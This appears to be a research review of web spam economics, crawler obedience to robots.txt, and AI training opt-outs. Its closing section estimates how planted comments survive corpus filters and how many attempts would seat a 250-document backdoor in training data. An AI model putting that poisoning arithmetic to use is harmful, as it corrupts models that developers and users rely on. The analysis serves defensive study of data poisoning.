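Once Wikipedia applied nofollow to all its outgoing links, spammers there had to rely mainly on readers who clicked. To examine how well this worked, West and colleagues assembled the first collection of Wikipedia link spam for *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011). They measured how many people saw each link, which depended on how long it lasted and how popular the article was. Spammers mostly counted on their links staying up and gathering views over time, and they did poorly because editors kept removing the links.

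The Signpost's *Recent research* (2011) describes the defences a spam link on Wikipedia had to pass. A blacklist of around 17,000 patterns rejected known spam addresses before an edit went live. Volunteers watching recent changes often reacted within seconds. Editors who followed particular articles caught more over the next minutes or days, and ordinary readers were the last defence.

*Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments* (West, Agrawal and colleagues, 2011) gives some idea of the scale of link spam. Over parts of February and March 2011, the researchers collected 188,210 newly added links to web pages. Trusted editors used rollback, a quick way to undo plainly unproductive edits, on 2,865 of them, or 1.5 percent. Excluding edits that made other changes left 1,095 clear cases of spam. The true amount is uncertain because this method misses spam that nobody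 noticed, which also lasts longest. West and colleagues described the spam of the time as annoying but not pervasive, and noted that most of it was not commercial.

*Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* also estimated that spammers could profit by getting many people to see a link before editors removed it. The researchers had more direct evidence from a live test but left it out of the paper, which The Signpost criticised. Bayer (2010), in *Large scale vandalism revealed to be "study" by university researcher*, reported that a doctoral student had posted conspicuous advertisements at the top of many Wikipedia articles in July 2010 to compare the income from spam with its cost. The advertisements linked to a fake online pharmacy that could not take payments.

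*Spamming for Science* later gave the results, along with those of a separate test in which researchers at Curtin University in Australia used spamming software on blogs and forums for a month:

| | Wikipedia | Blogs and forums |
|---|---|---|
| Sites targeted | 1 | 66,226 |
| Links that appeared publicly | 341 | 7,772 |
| Visits to the fake pharmacy | 6,307 | 2,059 |
| Attempted purchases | 8 | 3 |

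The 341 Wikipedia links lasted an average of 93 seconds each, or less than nine hours in total. About 14,000 people saw them, and the eight attempted purchases came to $1,940, or $5.69 per link. West and colleagues concluded that this income was well above the cost of posting, at least at first. Search engines would rarely have found a link in 93 seconds, so nearly all of the income would have come from clicks whether or not Wikipedia used nofollow.

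These figures are rough. With only eight orders, chance alone could have halved or doubled the total, and some visitors clicked because the link promised them a prize. Wikipedia's administrators also blocked the accounts, so a real spammer might not have been able to keep up the attack for long.

Filters and moderators stopped most of the spam on the blogs and forums, and about 12 percent of the targeted sites displayed a link. The three orders would have brought in about $730, or 1.1 cents per targeted site, if each had been worth as much as the average order on Wikipedia. A spammer whose software could post for a tenth of a cent would have earned back that cost many times over, not counting the cost of the pills. However, the software also left fake entries in websites' visitor logs, and these brought more visits than the posted links did.

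The two tests support a limited conclusion about nofollow: removing one reward does not end spam where posting is nearly free and another reward remains. The tests do not show why spammers carried on after 2005. Some may have wanted clicks, and others may have hoped to find undefended blogs. The conclusion implies that comment spam would keep reaching the makers of training corpora even if planted text had no effect on models, because spammers can earn money from clicks.

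The Wikipedia test also shows that the best tactics depend on the reward. A spammer who wants clicks can profit from a glaring advertisement that lasts a minute and a half, but that advertisement would probably be gone before a training crawler arrived. Someone who wants text to enter a corpus needs it to stay on the page, so they have more reason to make it inconspicuous.

### Why Google wanted the links back

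When Google began treating nofollow as a hint in September 2019, it explained that it had been losing useful information by ignoring these links. The words in a link often describe the page it leads to, which helps a search engine understand that page. Seeing all the links also makes unnatural patterns easier to detect. For example, the same link posted in 10,000 comments is an obvious pattern, but a search engine that discards every nofollow link cannot use it.

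Wikipedia put nofollow on every outgoing link, including references that editors had chosen with care, so Google's old policy denied those sources credit along with the spam. Meyer had warned of this in 2005. The new `ugc` and `sponsored` attributes let website owners label links more specifically. Owners also have a reason to label paid links honestly, because Google can penalize them for leaving one unmarked. Marking an ordinary link as sponsored loses at most the credit it would have passed on.

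Google did not expect the change to encourage comment spam, because moderation already deterred spammers and most nofollow links would still earn no ranking credit. This was Google's forecast about its own change, and Willison (2019) found the company "very unclear" about what the hints would do in practice.

If a counted link earns 1 cent and a comment costs 0.01 cents, as in the earlier arithmetic, a spammer breaks even when Google counts one spam link in a hundred. The hint system can therefore recover good links without making spam profitable again only if Google rarely confuses the two. Secrecy may help, because spammers can't easily learn which of their links Google counted.

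## Measurements of the search-spam business

Spam makes money only if someone eventually pays for something. Between 2008 and 2014, researchers centred on the University of California, San Diego traced the payments by joining spammers' networks and ordering goods from their shops. They studied email and search, but two of the things they measured, the cost of an attempt and the value of success, also determine whether planting text in a training corpus is profitable.

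### Who does what in the spam trade

Around 2000, a spammer selling pills might have sent the emails, run the website, taken the payments and shipped the orders. By 2010, separate businesses did most of these jobs, according to *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011). A business called an affiliate programme provided the online shop, arranged card payments and found a supplier to ship the goods. The spammer brought in visitors and typically kept 30 to 50 percent of each sale. Spammers could rent a botnet, a network of hacked computers controlled by one operator, to send their messages. The same business model supported blog spam and search manipulation.

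To trace the trade, the researchers collected almost a billion links from spam emails between August and October 2010. They visited the websites behind 98 percent of them and picked out those selling drugs, replica goods or pirated software. They compared the pages to group these shops into 45 affiliate programmes and brands. They then attempted 120 purchases, and 56 of the payments went through.

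Shops in the same programme nearly always used the same bank and drug shipper, which suggests the programme handled payment and delivery for all its spammers. Some suppliers served several programmes, including one in Chennai that shipped pills for at least three.

### How few sales can be enough

In spring 2008, several of the same researchers had infiltrated Storm, a botnet that sent spam email. They altered some of its messages so that the links led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy that they controlled. Almost 350 million of these messages went out over 26 days. Only 28 recipients reached the purchase page, about one for every 12.5 million messages, and their orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

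Sales came to about $7.80 per million messages, or $3.90 for the spammer if the affiliate programme took half. Hired senders reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so a spammer paying that price and keeping half the sales would have recovered about five cents of every dollar spent. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the advertisements themselves, at little extra cost. The altered messages came from about 1.5 percent of the botnet, so total sales may have been around $7,000 a day.

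These figures come from one email campaign and 28 would-be buyers, so they are no basis for predicting how people respond to a web page. They do show that a tiny success rate can be profitable when each attempt costs little enough. Planting text can likewise be profitable despite a low chance of being included in training data. A spammer who already owns the means of posting therefore has an advantage over one who has to rent them.

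### A botnet made of websites

Search manipulation can work with far fewer machines than email spam. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) studied GR, a botnet of hacked websites. Its code showed Google's crawler a page full of popular search terms and links to other hacked sites, then sent people who clicked on the resulting search listing to a scam. Anyone else saw the site's ordinary page, so owners had little reason to suspect anything.

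The researchers contacted owners of hacked sites, and after about 40 attempts one sent them the code. They worked out how it communicated and built imitation members of the botnet, which requested the current search terms and links from the operator's server. From October 2011 to June 2012 they checked the known sites every four hours. They could also look for GR's sites in Google results they had collected since April 2011 for an earlier project.

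The botnet had an average of 695 active sites at a time, and only 1,497 took part over the nine months. The Storm botnet, by comparison, gained and lost thousands of computers a day. When the researchers warned nearly 70 owners that their sites were infected, only seven removed the code. The operator was careless too, leaving a third of the sites on old versions of the code a month after one update. The botnet also kept linking to sites for weeks after they had removed the code.

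Wang and colleagues inferred from the low turnover that defenders were putting little pressure on the botnet. But their nine months of monitoring began after the botnet's busiest period. The earlier search data contained 3,822 of its sites between April and September 2011, so turnover may have been much higher when the botnet could make more money.

For ten days in late April 2011, GR accounted for 58 percent of the manipulated results that the researchers found for trending Google searches. Just before this period, on 15 April, Google had put warnings on 1,702 of GR's 2,807 results. The operator then directed the botnet's links to a different set of hacked sites, and results without warnings multiplied. During the ten days, manipulated results for the same searches nearly tripled within a day, from 374 to 1,089. Google took more than two days to start counteracting them.

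The operator also revised the code when Google changed its service. An update in October 2011 responded to a change in the information Google gave websites about visitors from its search results. Over time the botnet shifted from targeting trending topics to targeting searches for cheap software, and by March 2012 it was redirecting only visitors from Google's image search.

GR's biggest decline came when it lost its best source of income. Until the summer of 2011, it sent most visitors to fake antivirus programs, which trick people into paying to remove infections they don't have. The FBI then acted against that industry, and from July to October hardly any of GR's results led to a scam. The operator tried sending visitors to malicious downloads and pirated software, and sent more of them to a company that paid for clicks, but activity never returned to its earlier level.

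This was only one operator, and Google's warnings had already reduced the number of working results in May and June. Still, the switch to other scams is more consistent with a loss of income than with a loss of rankings.

### Demoting results and seizing shops

In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) examined whether such countermeasures reduced sales. They studied the trade in counterfeit luxury goods, where a copy of a $2,400 handbag might sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. From November 2013 to July 2014, they monitored 100 search terms for each of 16 brands or product types, checking the top 100 Google results every day. They found 2.7 million manipulated listings leading to 7,484 shops. A classifier, initially trained on 491 hand-labelled pages, attributed 58 percent of the listings to 52 campaigns.

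The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers could estimate sales by starting test orders. If one test order is number 1,000 and another a week later is number 1,071, other people have started 70 orders in between. That count is an upper limit on sales, because some of those people will have left without paying. The researchers started 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and stopped each time before entering card details.

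In the four campaigns examined most closely, orders rose and fell with the number of search listings. KEY, the campaign with the most hacked or purpose-built entry pages, lost most of its listings in mid-December 2013. Orders at its shops slowed soon afterwards, and the shops later stopped processing purchases. Google may have demoted the pages, but its warnings might also have put buyers off, or the campaign might have stopped promoting its pages.

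Search engines may also need to demote spam listings well below the top ten results to affect sales. During most of March 2014, a campaign called MOONKIS had almost no listings in the top ten results but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high.

Google's warnings for hacked sites covered only 2.5 percent of the manipulated listings. Where the researchers could estimate the delay, Google took between 13 and 32 days on average to add the warning. It usually labelled only a site's home page, although the manipulated listings often led to other pages.

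Brand owners went to court to seize the shops' domain names. Two firms working for them seized almost 40,000 names in a little over two years, but this affected only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study, and those had typically been running for about two months. Campaigns kept spare domains ready. When one shop lost its name, its orders dropped immediately, but within 24 hours the campaign was sending visitors to a new address. The campaigns replaced 187 of the 290 seized shops, on average within one to two weeks. A new domain cost a few dollars, and seizing it through the courts could cost 50 to 100 times as much.

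### Payment as a weak point

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers would find harder to replace. They compared three services that shops needed, weighting each provider by the amount of spam that depended on it:

| Service | Concentration | Alternatives | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | One registrar handled almost 40% of advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
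| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of hacked computers | As little as $30 a month for hosting that resists complaints |
| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | Few banks willing to take such customers | Several days or weeks for a new account |

The 95 percent figure is a share of spam volume, so it does not mean that the three banks handled 95 percent of the money. It is also based on the assumption that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. The researchers continued placing orders for four months, during which many programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

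A few banks also handled the payments in a small sample from a different trade. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang and colleagues completed purchases from 16 shops selling counterfeit goods, and three banks in China and Korea handled all the payments.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks that serve spammers. Researchers could identify a new bank with a few test purchases, and issuers could block it faster than a spammer could open another account. *Click Trajectories* did not test this proposal. GR's decline after the action against fake antivirus sellers is consistent with it, because in both cases spammers can still attract visitors but lose the means to earn money from them.

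Blocking payments would reduce a counterfeit shop's earnings whether it found customers through search, email or text planted in training data. It would not work against a lawful loan company, which would keep its bank account, or a government spreading propaganda, which has no sales to block.

### Product reviews after ranking updates

Many product-review sites use affiliate links, which earn them a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the search results did. Higher-ranked pages also tended to show more signs of search engine optimisation and lower text quality.

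An affiliate link does not make a review spam. The study also does not show that search engines reward poor writing, since sites that earn commissions may, for example, have more money to spend on their rankings.

Review spam repeatedly disappeared from the search results and came back. The researchers said that changes to Google's ranking had only "a temporary positive effect", according to Fast Company Middle East. But Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start of the study, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Study Google Search Is Getting Worse* (2024). Repeated updates may therefore keep spam down even if the effect of each one fades. Text quality fell in all three search engines' results, so the web itself may have been getting worse.

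Some promoters place pages on established websites to borrow their search ranking, a practice called parasite SEO. Google defended its policy against the practice in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*, after the European Commission opened an investigation. Such pages could also have an advantage in training data, because Common Crawl takes more pages from well-linked domains.

### Which patterns carry over to training data

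There is strong evidence that spammers divide the work among themselves. The counterfeit luxury trade seems to have worked without affiliate programmes, but it too relied on outside suppliers and payment companies. People who sell comments or access to hacked pages could, with little change to their work, take on customers who want to influence AI models.

Sellers would have difficulty charging commission, though, because someone who buys a product on a chatbot's advice may not arrive through a link that identifies who sold the post. Sellers would probably have to charge per post instead.

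There is less evidence that the cost of spam falls over time. Levchenko and colleagues cite prices of $5 to $10 per thousand hacked computers in Asia and about $200 per thousand in Western countries. These prices are low, but none of these studies tracked prices over several years or measured the cost of writing text good enough to pass a quality filter. GR built its pages by rearranging snippets from search results, which is cheap but might not produce text that a corpus maker would keep.

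There is better evidence that spammers move to whatever still pays. GR switched scams, and a single counterfeit campaign could promote more than 90 shops selling 30 brands, which let it shift its effort when one brand's owner fought back. But GR was less active after 2011, which suggests that some spamming stops when the most profitable option disappears. If search spam becomes less profitable, some spammers may start planting text for models, but others may turn to different scams or give up.

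Search spam can enter training data only if the crawler collecting that data receives it. GR showed its manipulated pages only to Google's crawler, so Common Crawl would have received the ordinary version of each site. That protection depends on spammers caring only about search, because an operator who wanted to influence models could show the manipulated pages to other crawlers too. In the counterfeit trade, some pages gave crawlers and people the same keyword-filled text, which Common Crawl could have archived.

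There is good evidence that warnings and domain seizures have only a temporary effect. The evidence is less certain for ranking changes, because outside researchers can't see what else changed at the same time. Unlike a search engine, which has to keep up with spammers every day, a corpus maker can wait. Someone who builds a corpus in December from pages crawled in April can use blocklists compiled since the crawl, provided they kept the pages' addresses, and spammers can't alter the archived copies.

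## Field measurements: which crawlers obey and which publishers opt out

A publisher who disallows a crawler in robots.txt makes any text planted on the site less likely to enter the training corpus, provided the crawler obeys. The same rule keeps out the publisher's own writing. The overall effect depends on which crawlers obey and on whether reliable publishers opt out more often than unreliable ones.

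### An experiment with four robots.txt files

In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues logged 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at Duke University (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first, the site's usual file, asked bots to avoid only a few pages. The second asked them to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third asked most of them to stay within one section of the site, and the fourth asked most of them to avoid the whole site. The last two files exempted eight bots, mainly the crawlers of large search engines.

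Kim and colleagues scored each bot from 0 to 1 for obedience. The average was 0.618 for the delay, 0.314 for the partial ban and 0.261 for the full ban. They concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

However, the three scores measure different things. The delay score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, so a slow bot could score well without reading the rule, and a bot that came only once counted as obedient. The full-ban score is the share of requests that went to robots.txt, the only file bots were still allowed to request. A bot that read robots.txt once and then requested nine pages would score 0.1, even if it had requested a thousand before the ban. Kim and colleagues also compared each bot with its own behaviour under the usual file and found that many had already been keeping to the 30-second delay.

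The averages also give more weight to bots that visit more often. Search engine crawlers and a group of miscellaneous bots accounted for nearly 60 percent of the visits under the full ban, and scored only 0.186 and 0.016, respectively. Bots that collect AI training data complied best with the full ban, averaging 0.771, compared with 0.560 for the delay and 0.352 for the partial ban.

### Training crawlers and fetchers

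AI companies run training crawlers, which collect pages for a corpus, and separate fetchers, which open a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. Planted text normally reaches a corpus through training crawlers, but Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that a page opened by a fetcher could also end up in the training data if the company trains on its users' conversations.

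Liu and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, San Diego, tested AI bots on websites of their own. Only eight of the bots on their list visited, and seven of those obeyed robots.txt. The table compares their results with the scores from Duke.

| Bot | Operator | Job | Duke, partial ban | Duke, full ban | Obeyed in San Diego's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 0.305 | 1.000 | Yes |
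| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Training | No score | No score | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training | No score | No score | Yes |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | 0.000 | 0.028 | No |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | AI search | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | 0.444 | 0.043 | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetching for users | 0.131 | 1.000 | Yes |

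The two studies agree on the training crawlers they both tested, except for GPTBot's low score under the partial ban. ByteDance had not promised that Bytespider would obey robots.txt. Applebot's results conflict, and a normally obedient bot might score badly for at least two reasons. It may not have noticed the new rules, since each file was up for only two weeks and fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers at Duke reread robots.txt within a week. Some of the requests may also have come from impostors, which Kim and colleagues blamed for some of the disobedience they saw.

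The evidence on fetchers is less consistent. ChatGPT-User obeyed both the full ban at Duke and the rules Liu and colleagues used in San Diego. But in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025), Cui, Zha and colleagues found that it opened disallowed addresses on a server they ran, although OpenAI had said it would honour robots.txt. They also found that ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot, which belongs to the AI search company Perplexity, had read live information on websites that disallowed them. The companies disagree on whether robots.txt should apply to fetchers. Perplexity told publishers that Perplexity-User, the bot it sends when a user asks about a page, does not follow robots.txt.

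All these results describe bots that identify themselves, and companies that openly identify their bots may also be more likely to obey. At Duke, only 11,291 of about 232,000 network addresses belonged to known bots. The rest included human readers and programs that gave no recognisable name. Headless browsers, which are ordinary browsers that a program runs without a visible window, scored 0.011 under the full ban. If someone collects training text with a headless browser, publishers cannot tell from their logs which model the text is for.

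The results suggest that robots.txt keeps planted text on a disallowed page away from the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl. It does not protect a corpus collected by a crawler like Bytespider or by an anonymous one.

### Other routes into a model

Cui and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files from the million most popular domains and searched them for 18 bots connected with language models. At least one of these bots was named in 42,930 files, about 7 percent, and GPTBot was named in about 2 percent. The 7 percent figure overstates AI opt-outs, because a site can name a bot in order to allow it, and the 18 include the ordinary search crawlers of Bing and Baidu. Even if a crawler obeys an opt-out, the text can still enter training data by another route.

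In 5,880 cases, the rules for an AI company's own bot conflicted with those for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. For example, a publisher that disallows GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, but allows CCBot still leaves its text available to anyone who trains on Common Crawl's archive. Cui and colleagues also found that FineWeb, a public corpus built from that archive, contains text from domains that explicitly restrict AI training.

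They then tested whether models had memorised 2,622 sentences from restricted websites. Closed models reproduced 382 and open models 93. This suggests the models had trained on the text, but not that a crawler broke a rule. The developer may have collected the page before the publisher restricted it, or found the same article on another site.

Chatbots that look things up also get text indirectly, through search engines. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed every visiting bot different invented details, called canary tokens. One bot might read that Alice comes from New York and another that she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later answers "Los Angeles", its information must have come through the second bot. Many of the 18 chatbots they questioned repeated details that the sites had shown only to a search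 engine's crawler. Some chatbots used bots that identified themselves as ordinary browsers.

Seiden and colleagues then tried to withdraw the information. Disallowing the bots or taking a site offline made little difference once a search engine or chatbot company had indexed the pages. This experiment tested retrieval, so it doesn't show how long planted text survives in training data. It does mean that a publisher that blocks AI bots but allows search engines may still be supplying chatbots with its pages, including any spam in the comments.

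These experiments tested only robots.txt, and a crawler that obeys robots.txt may still ignore nofollow. To test nofollow, a researcher could create two new pages, link to one normally and to the other with nofollow, and see which crawlers request each page. This test could check whether Common Crawl follows its stated policy of honouring nofollow.

### Reliable and unreliable news sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news websites with 710 misinformation websites. They took the labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources for accuracy and bias. They then looked for rules about 63 AI bots. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI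 bots on average, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

The gap between the shares of reputable and misinformation sites that block AI bots has grown quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI published GPTBot's name, 23 percent of reputable sites disallowed an AI bot. That share reached 50 percent by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

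Some publishers evidently reacted to how particular crawlers behaved. In June 2024, news reports accused PerplexityBot of ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 reputable sites that had given it partial access blocked it completely.

The misinformation sites may have left their pages open because their owners knew little about AI crawlers, lacked the skill to exclude them or wanted to be crawled, but the data do not show which. Differences in popularity do not fully explain the gap. Among the sites that disallowed an AI bot, the two groups had similar popularity distributions only within about the 10,000 most visited websites.

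Outright blocking follows a different pattern from robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites refused. When they used Anthropic-AI, another name associated with Anthropic, 18.0 percent of reputable sites and 10.2 percent of misinformation sites refused. Misinformation sites therefore block some AI bots without mentioning them in robots.txt. Hosting companies may be responsible for part of this blocking, and that part would be weak evidence of what the site owners want.

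### Opt-outs that platforms set

News publishers opt out of AI training more often than most websites do. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found that only 1.3 percent opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of the world's most popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the others.

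Lawenda wanted to know who had made each choice, so he compared the robots.txt files with templates that web companies give their customers. In the Czech Republic, 78 percent of the opt-outs were default settings chosen by a platform or hosting company, and in Slovakia 71 percent. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for merchants. In August or September 2026 it began adding this line to their robots.txt files:

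```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Merchants can change the setting, but about 60 percent of the Czech and Slovak shops had the line, and only about 1 percent had a version that allowed everything. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84 percent.

Few owners opt out when they have to do it themselves. Defaults reached 60 to 95 percent of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1 percent. Nofollow also spread through defaults. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now disallows AI training by default on domains that carry advertising.

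A platform's default can thus change the inclusion probability for thousands of sites at once, including for any fake reviews that spammers have posted there. But Shoptet's line does not block CCBot, so the shops' pages still enter Common Crawl's archive, and the opt-out works only if whoever builds a corpus later checks for it.

Lawenda also found that Common Crawl's records underrepresent sites that opt out. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.78 percent of the working sites missing from Common Crawl's recent records opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of those in them. The difference came from sites that disallow CCBot, as one would expect if CCBot obeys robots.txt. Researchers who look only at sites in the archive therefore miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

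### How honouring opt-outs changes the mix

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages from news sites, of which 900 are reliable and 100 are not. Its makers have ignored robots.txt until now. If they begin to honour opt-outs, and if Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' rates for sites also hold for pages, 60 percent of the reliable pages disappear, leaving 360. Only 9.1 percent of the unreliable pages do, leaving about 91. The unreliable share is then

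91 / (360 + 91) ≈ 20 percent

so it has doubled from 10 percent. This is best read as an upper bound, and the real shift is probably smaller for several reasons.

The 60 percent rate counts sites that disallow at least one AI bot, but each corpus depends on particular crawlers. For CCBot, 48.31 percent of the reputable sites and 3.14 percent of the misinformation sites disallowed it. At those rates, the unreliable share rises to 17 percent.

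The calculation also assumes that corpus makers previously ignored every opt-out. Because CCBot already obeys robots.txt, a corpus made from recent Common Crawl pages already reflects much of this change, though one that includes older crawls still contains articles collected before the publishers opted out. Misinformation sites that block crawlers outright are absent whether or not corpus makers honor opt-outs. Reliable text can also return if AI companies pay for it. Liu and colleagues noticed that some popular websites had recently lifted their restrictions, probably after signing licensing deals with AI companies.

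News makes up only part of a corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, with 45 from reliable news sites, 5 from misinformation sites and 950 from everywhere else. If the news sites opt out at the CCBot rates and 2 percent of the other pages are also removed, the misinformation share stays at about 0.5 percent. Opt-outs could remove much more text, because large sites opt out more often. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training corpora. If 26.5 percent of the other pages were removed, the misinformation share would rise to 0.67 percent.

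Counting sites could understate the loss of reliable pages, because it gives a small local paper the same weight as a national one with a million articles. If the largest reputable publishers opt out more often than the rest, the loss could exceed 60 percent, and the 20 percent figure would no longer be an upper limit. The labels also depend partly on judgment and mainly cover English-language sites.

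When reliable publishers opt out, someone who runs a misinformation site still keeps nearly all their pages in the corpus. This makes an attack easier if it depends on the planted text's share of the corpus, but gives no advantage if it depends on a fixed number of copies, as in the backdoor experiments. A spammer who leaves comments on reputable news sites loses about half of those pages in a corpus that relies on CCBot, unless they move to sites that still allow the crawler.

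### The shared opt-out of October 2026

Publishers have had to list each company's crawler separately, which means that a new crawler can visit until they hear about it. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt entry against AI training. Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the IETF the same day and said that Anthropic had begun to support it. Rijo reproduces its example:

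```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose where robots.txt normally names a crawler. The other two lines work as usual, and the longer matching path takes precedence, so the publisher opts out of training for everything except its press kit.

A site that disallows all crawlers with an asterisk has not expressed a training preference under this scheme. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that a wildcard group can never match the new name, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*, confirms that even a complete wildcard ban does not count as an objection to training. The new name refers to a use rather than a crawler, so the asterisk does not cover it. An owner may have written the wildcard rule years ago to spare a slow server, without thinking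 of AI.

The wildcard ban is still a request that crawlers stay away. But if the publisher allows a search engine's crawler by name in the same file, that crawler may fetch the pages for search, and its operator will find no refusal of training under the new entry.

The companies will start at different times:

- Microsoft will honour the entry from 1 February 2027.
- Google intends to support it in early 2027.
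- OpenAI said on 30 October that it aimed to do so "in the coming months".
- Anthropic has given no date.

*One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) gave the same dates for Microsoft and Google on 28 November. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* also says that the company's existing crawler controls will remain. On 1 March 2027, by contrast, Microsoft will stop treating two older page instructions, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs. Site owners who rely on these instructions will lose their opt-out unless they switch, and Lawenda's results suggest that many will not.

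Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper notes that anyone can submit a draft and that more than 1,000 arrive each year, although support from four of the largest companies could make this one a standard in practice. An IETF working group has already adopted two others. One defines terms such as "AI training", and the other explains how to attach preferences to web content. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a new line, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, which can appear under an asterisk. Sasson points out that Google's robots.txt software discards lines it does not recognise. Crawlers already in use can, however, read Kelley's format. Cooper criticises Kelley's draft for omitting a matching entry for search, which would have let publishers accept search and refuse training in the same way.

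Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers still depend on the companies' goodwill. EU law gives publishers some support. Lawenda explains that EU copyright law allows text mining unless the rights holder has opted out "by machine-readable means", and that the AI Act obliges model providers to respect such opt-outs. It is unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision.

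Compliance with the new shared opt-out will be harder to measure than compliance with an ordinary ban. At Duke, the server's log recorded requests for closed pages. Under the opt-out, a company may fetch a page for search but must leave it out of training, and publishers can't observe whether it does. An outside researcher could put a canary token on an opted-out page and check whether later models can reproduce it, but would have to switch off the models' web search and wait for the next round of training.

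## Pipeline tests: how much planted text reaches a corpus

A crawler's visit only gets planted text into an archive, and most archived pages never become training data. In an analysis called HALFLIFE, Graf and colleagues estimated the probability that planted text would be included in training data by measuring each of the three factors in their formula. For comments on web pages, the probability was slightly more than one in a thousand.

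### Following a comment through the pipeline

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for the code of comment systems such as WordPress's. They found it on 3.4 percent of the pages and used this share as the chance that a page accepts planted text.

To measure the second factor, the researchers simulated the planting, because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites and their readers. They replaced the comments on archived pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Resiliparse, the text extractor used to build Dolma 3 and DCLM. The planted text survived extraction 71.9 percent of the time.

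They then applied Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed them all. The table shows how many of a million crawled pages remain after each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
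| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The inclusion probability is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, a small difference that it does not explain.

The filters did little to single out planted text. Pages passed 7.2 percent of the time with their original comments and 5.5 percent with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not rise significantly. Both results make sense if the filters judge whole documents, because 37 words make little difference to a long page. A spammer therefore gains little from revising a comment, and a stricter quality filter would remove planted text mainly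 by removing the pages around it.

### How many attempts 250 copies would take

Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. Getting that many into the corpus would take about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts, or $1,900 at one cent each. With the introduction's figure of 0.15 percent, it would take about 167,000.

This calculation counts every page without comments as a failed attempt, but a spammer can see whether a page has a comment section before writing anything. About 4 percent of published comments reach the corpus (0.719 × 0.055), so 250 copies require only about 6,300 published comments. A spammer aiming at an English corpus could need fewer, since some of the losses in the table presumably come from pages in other languages.

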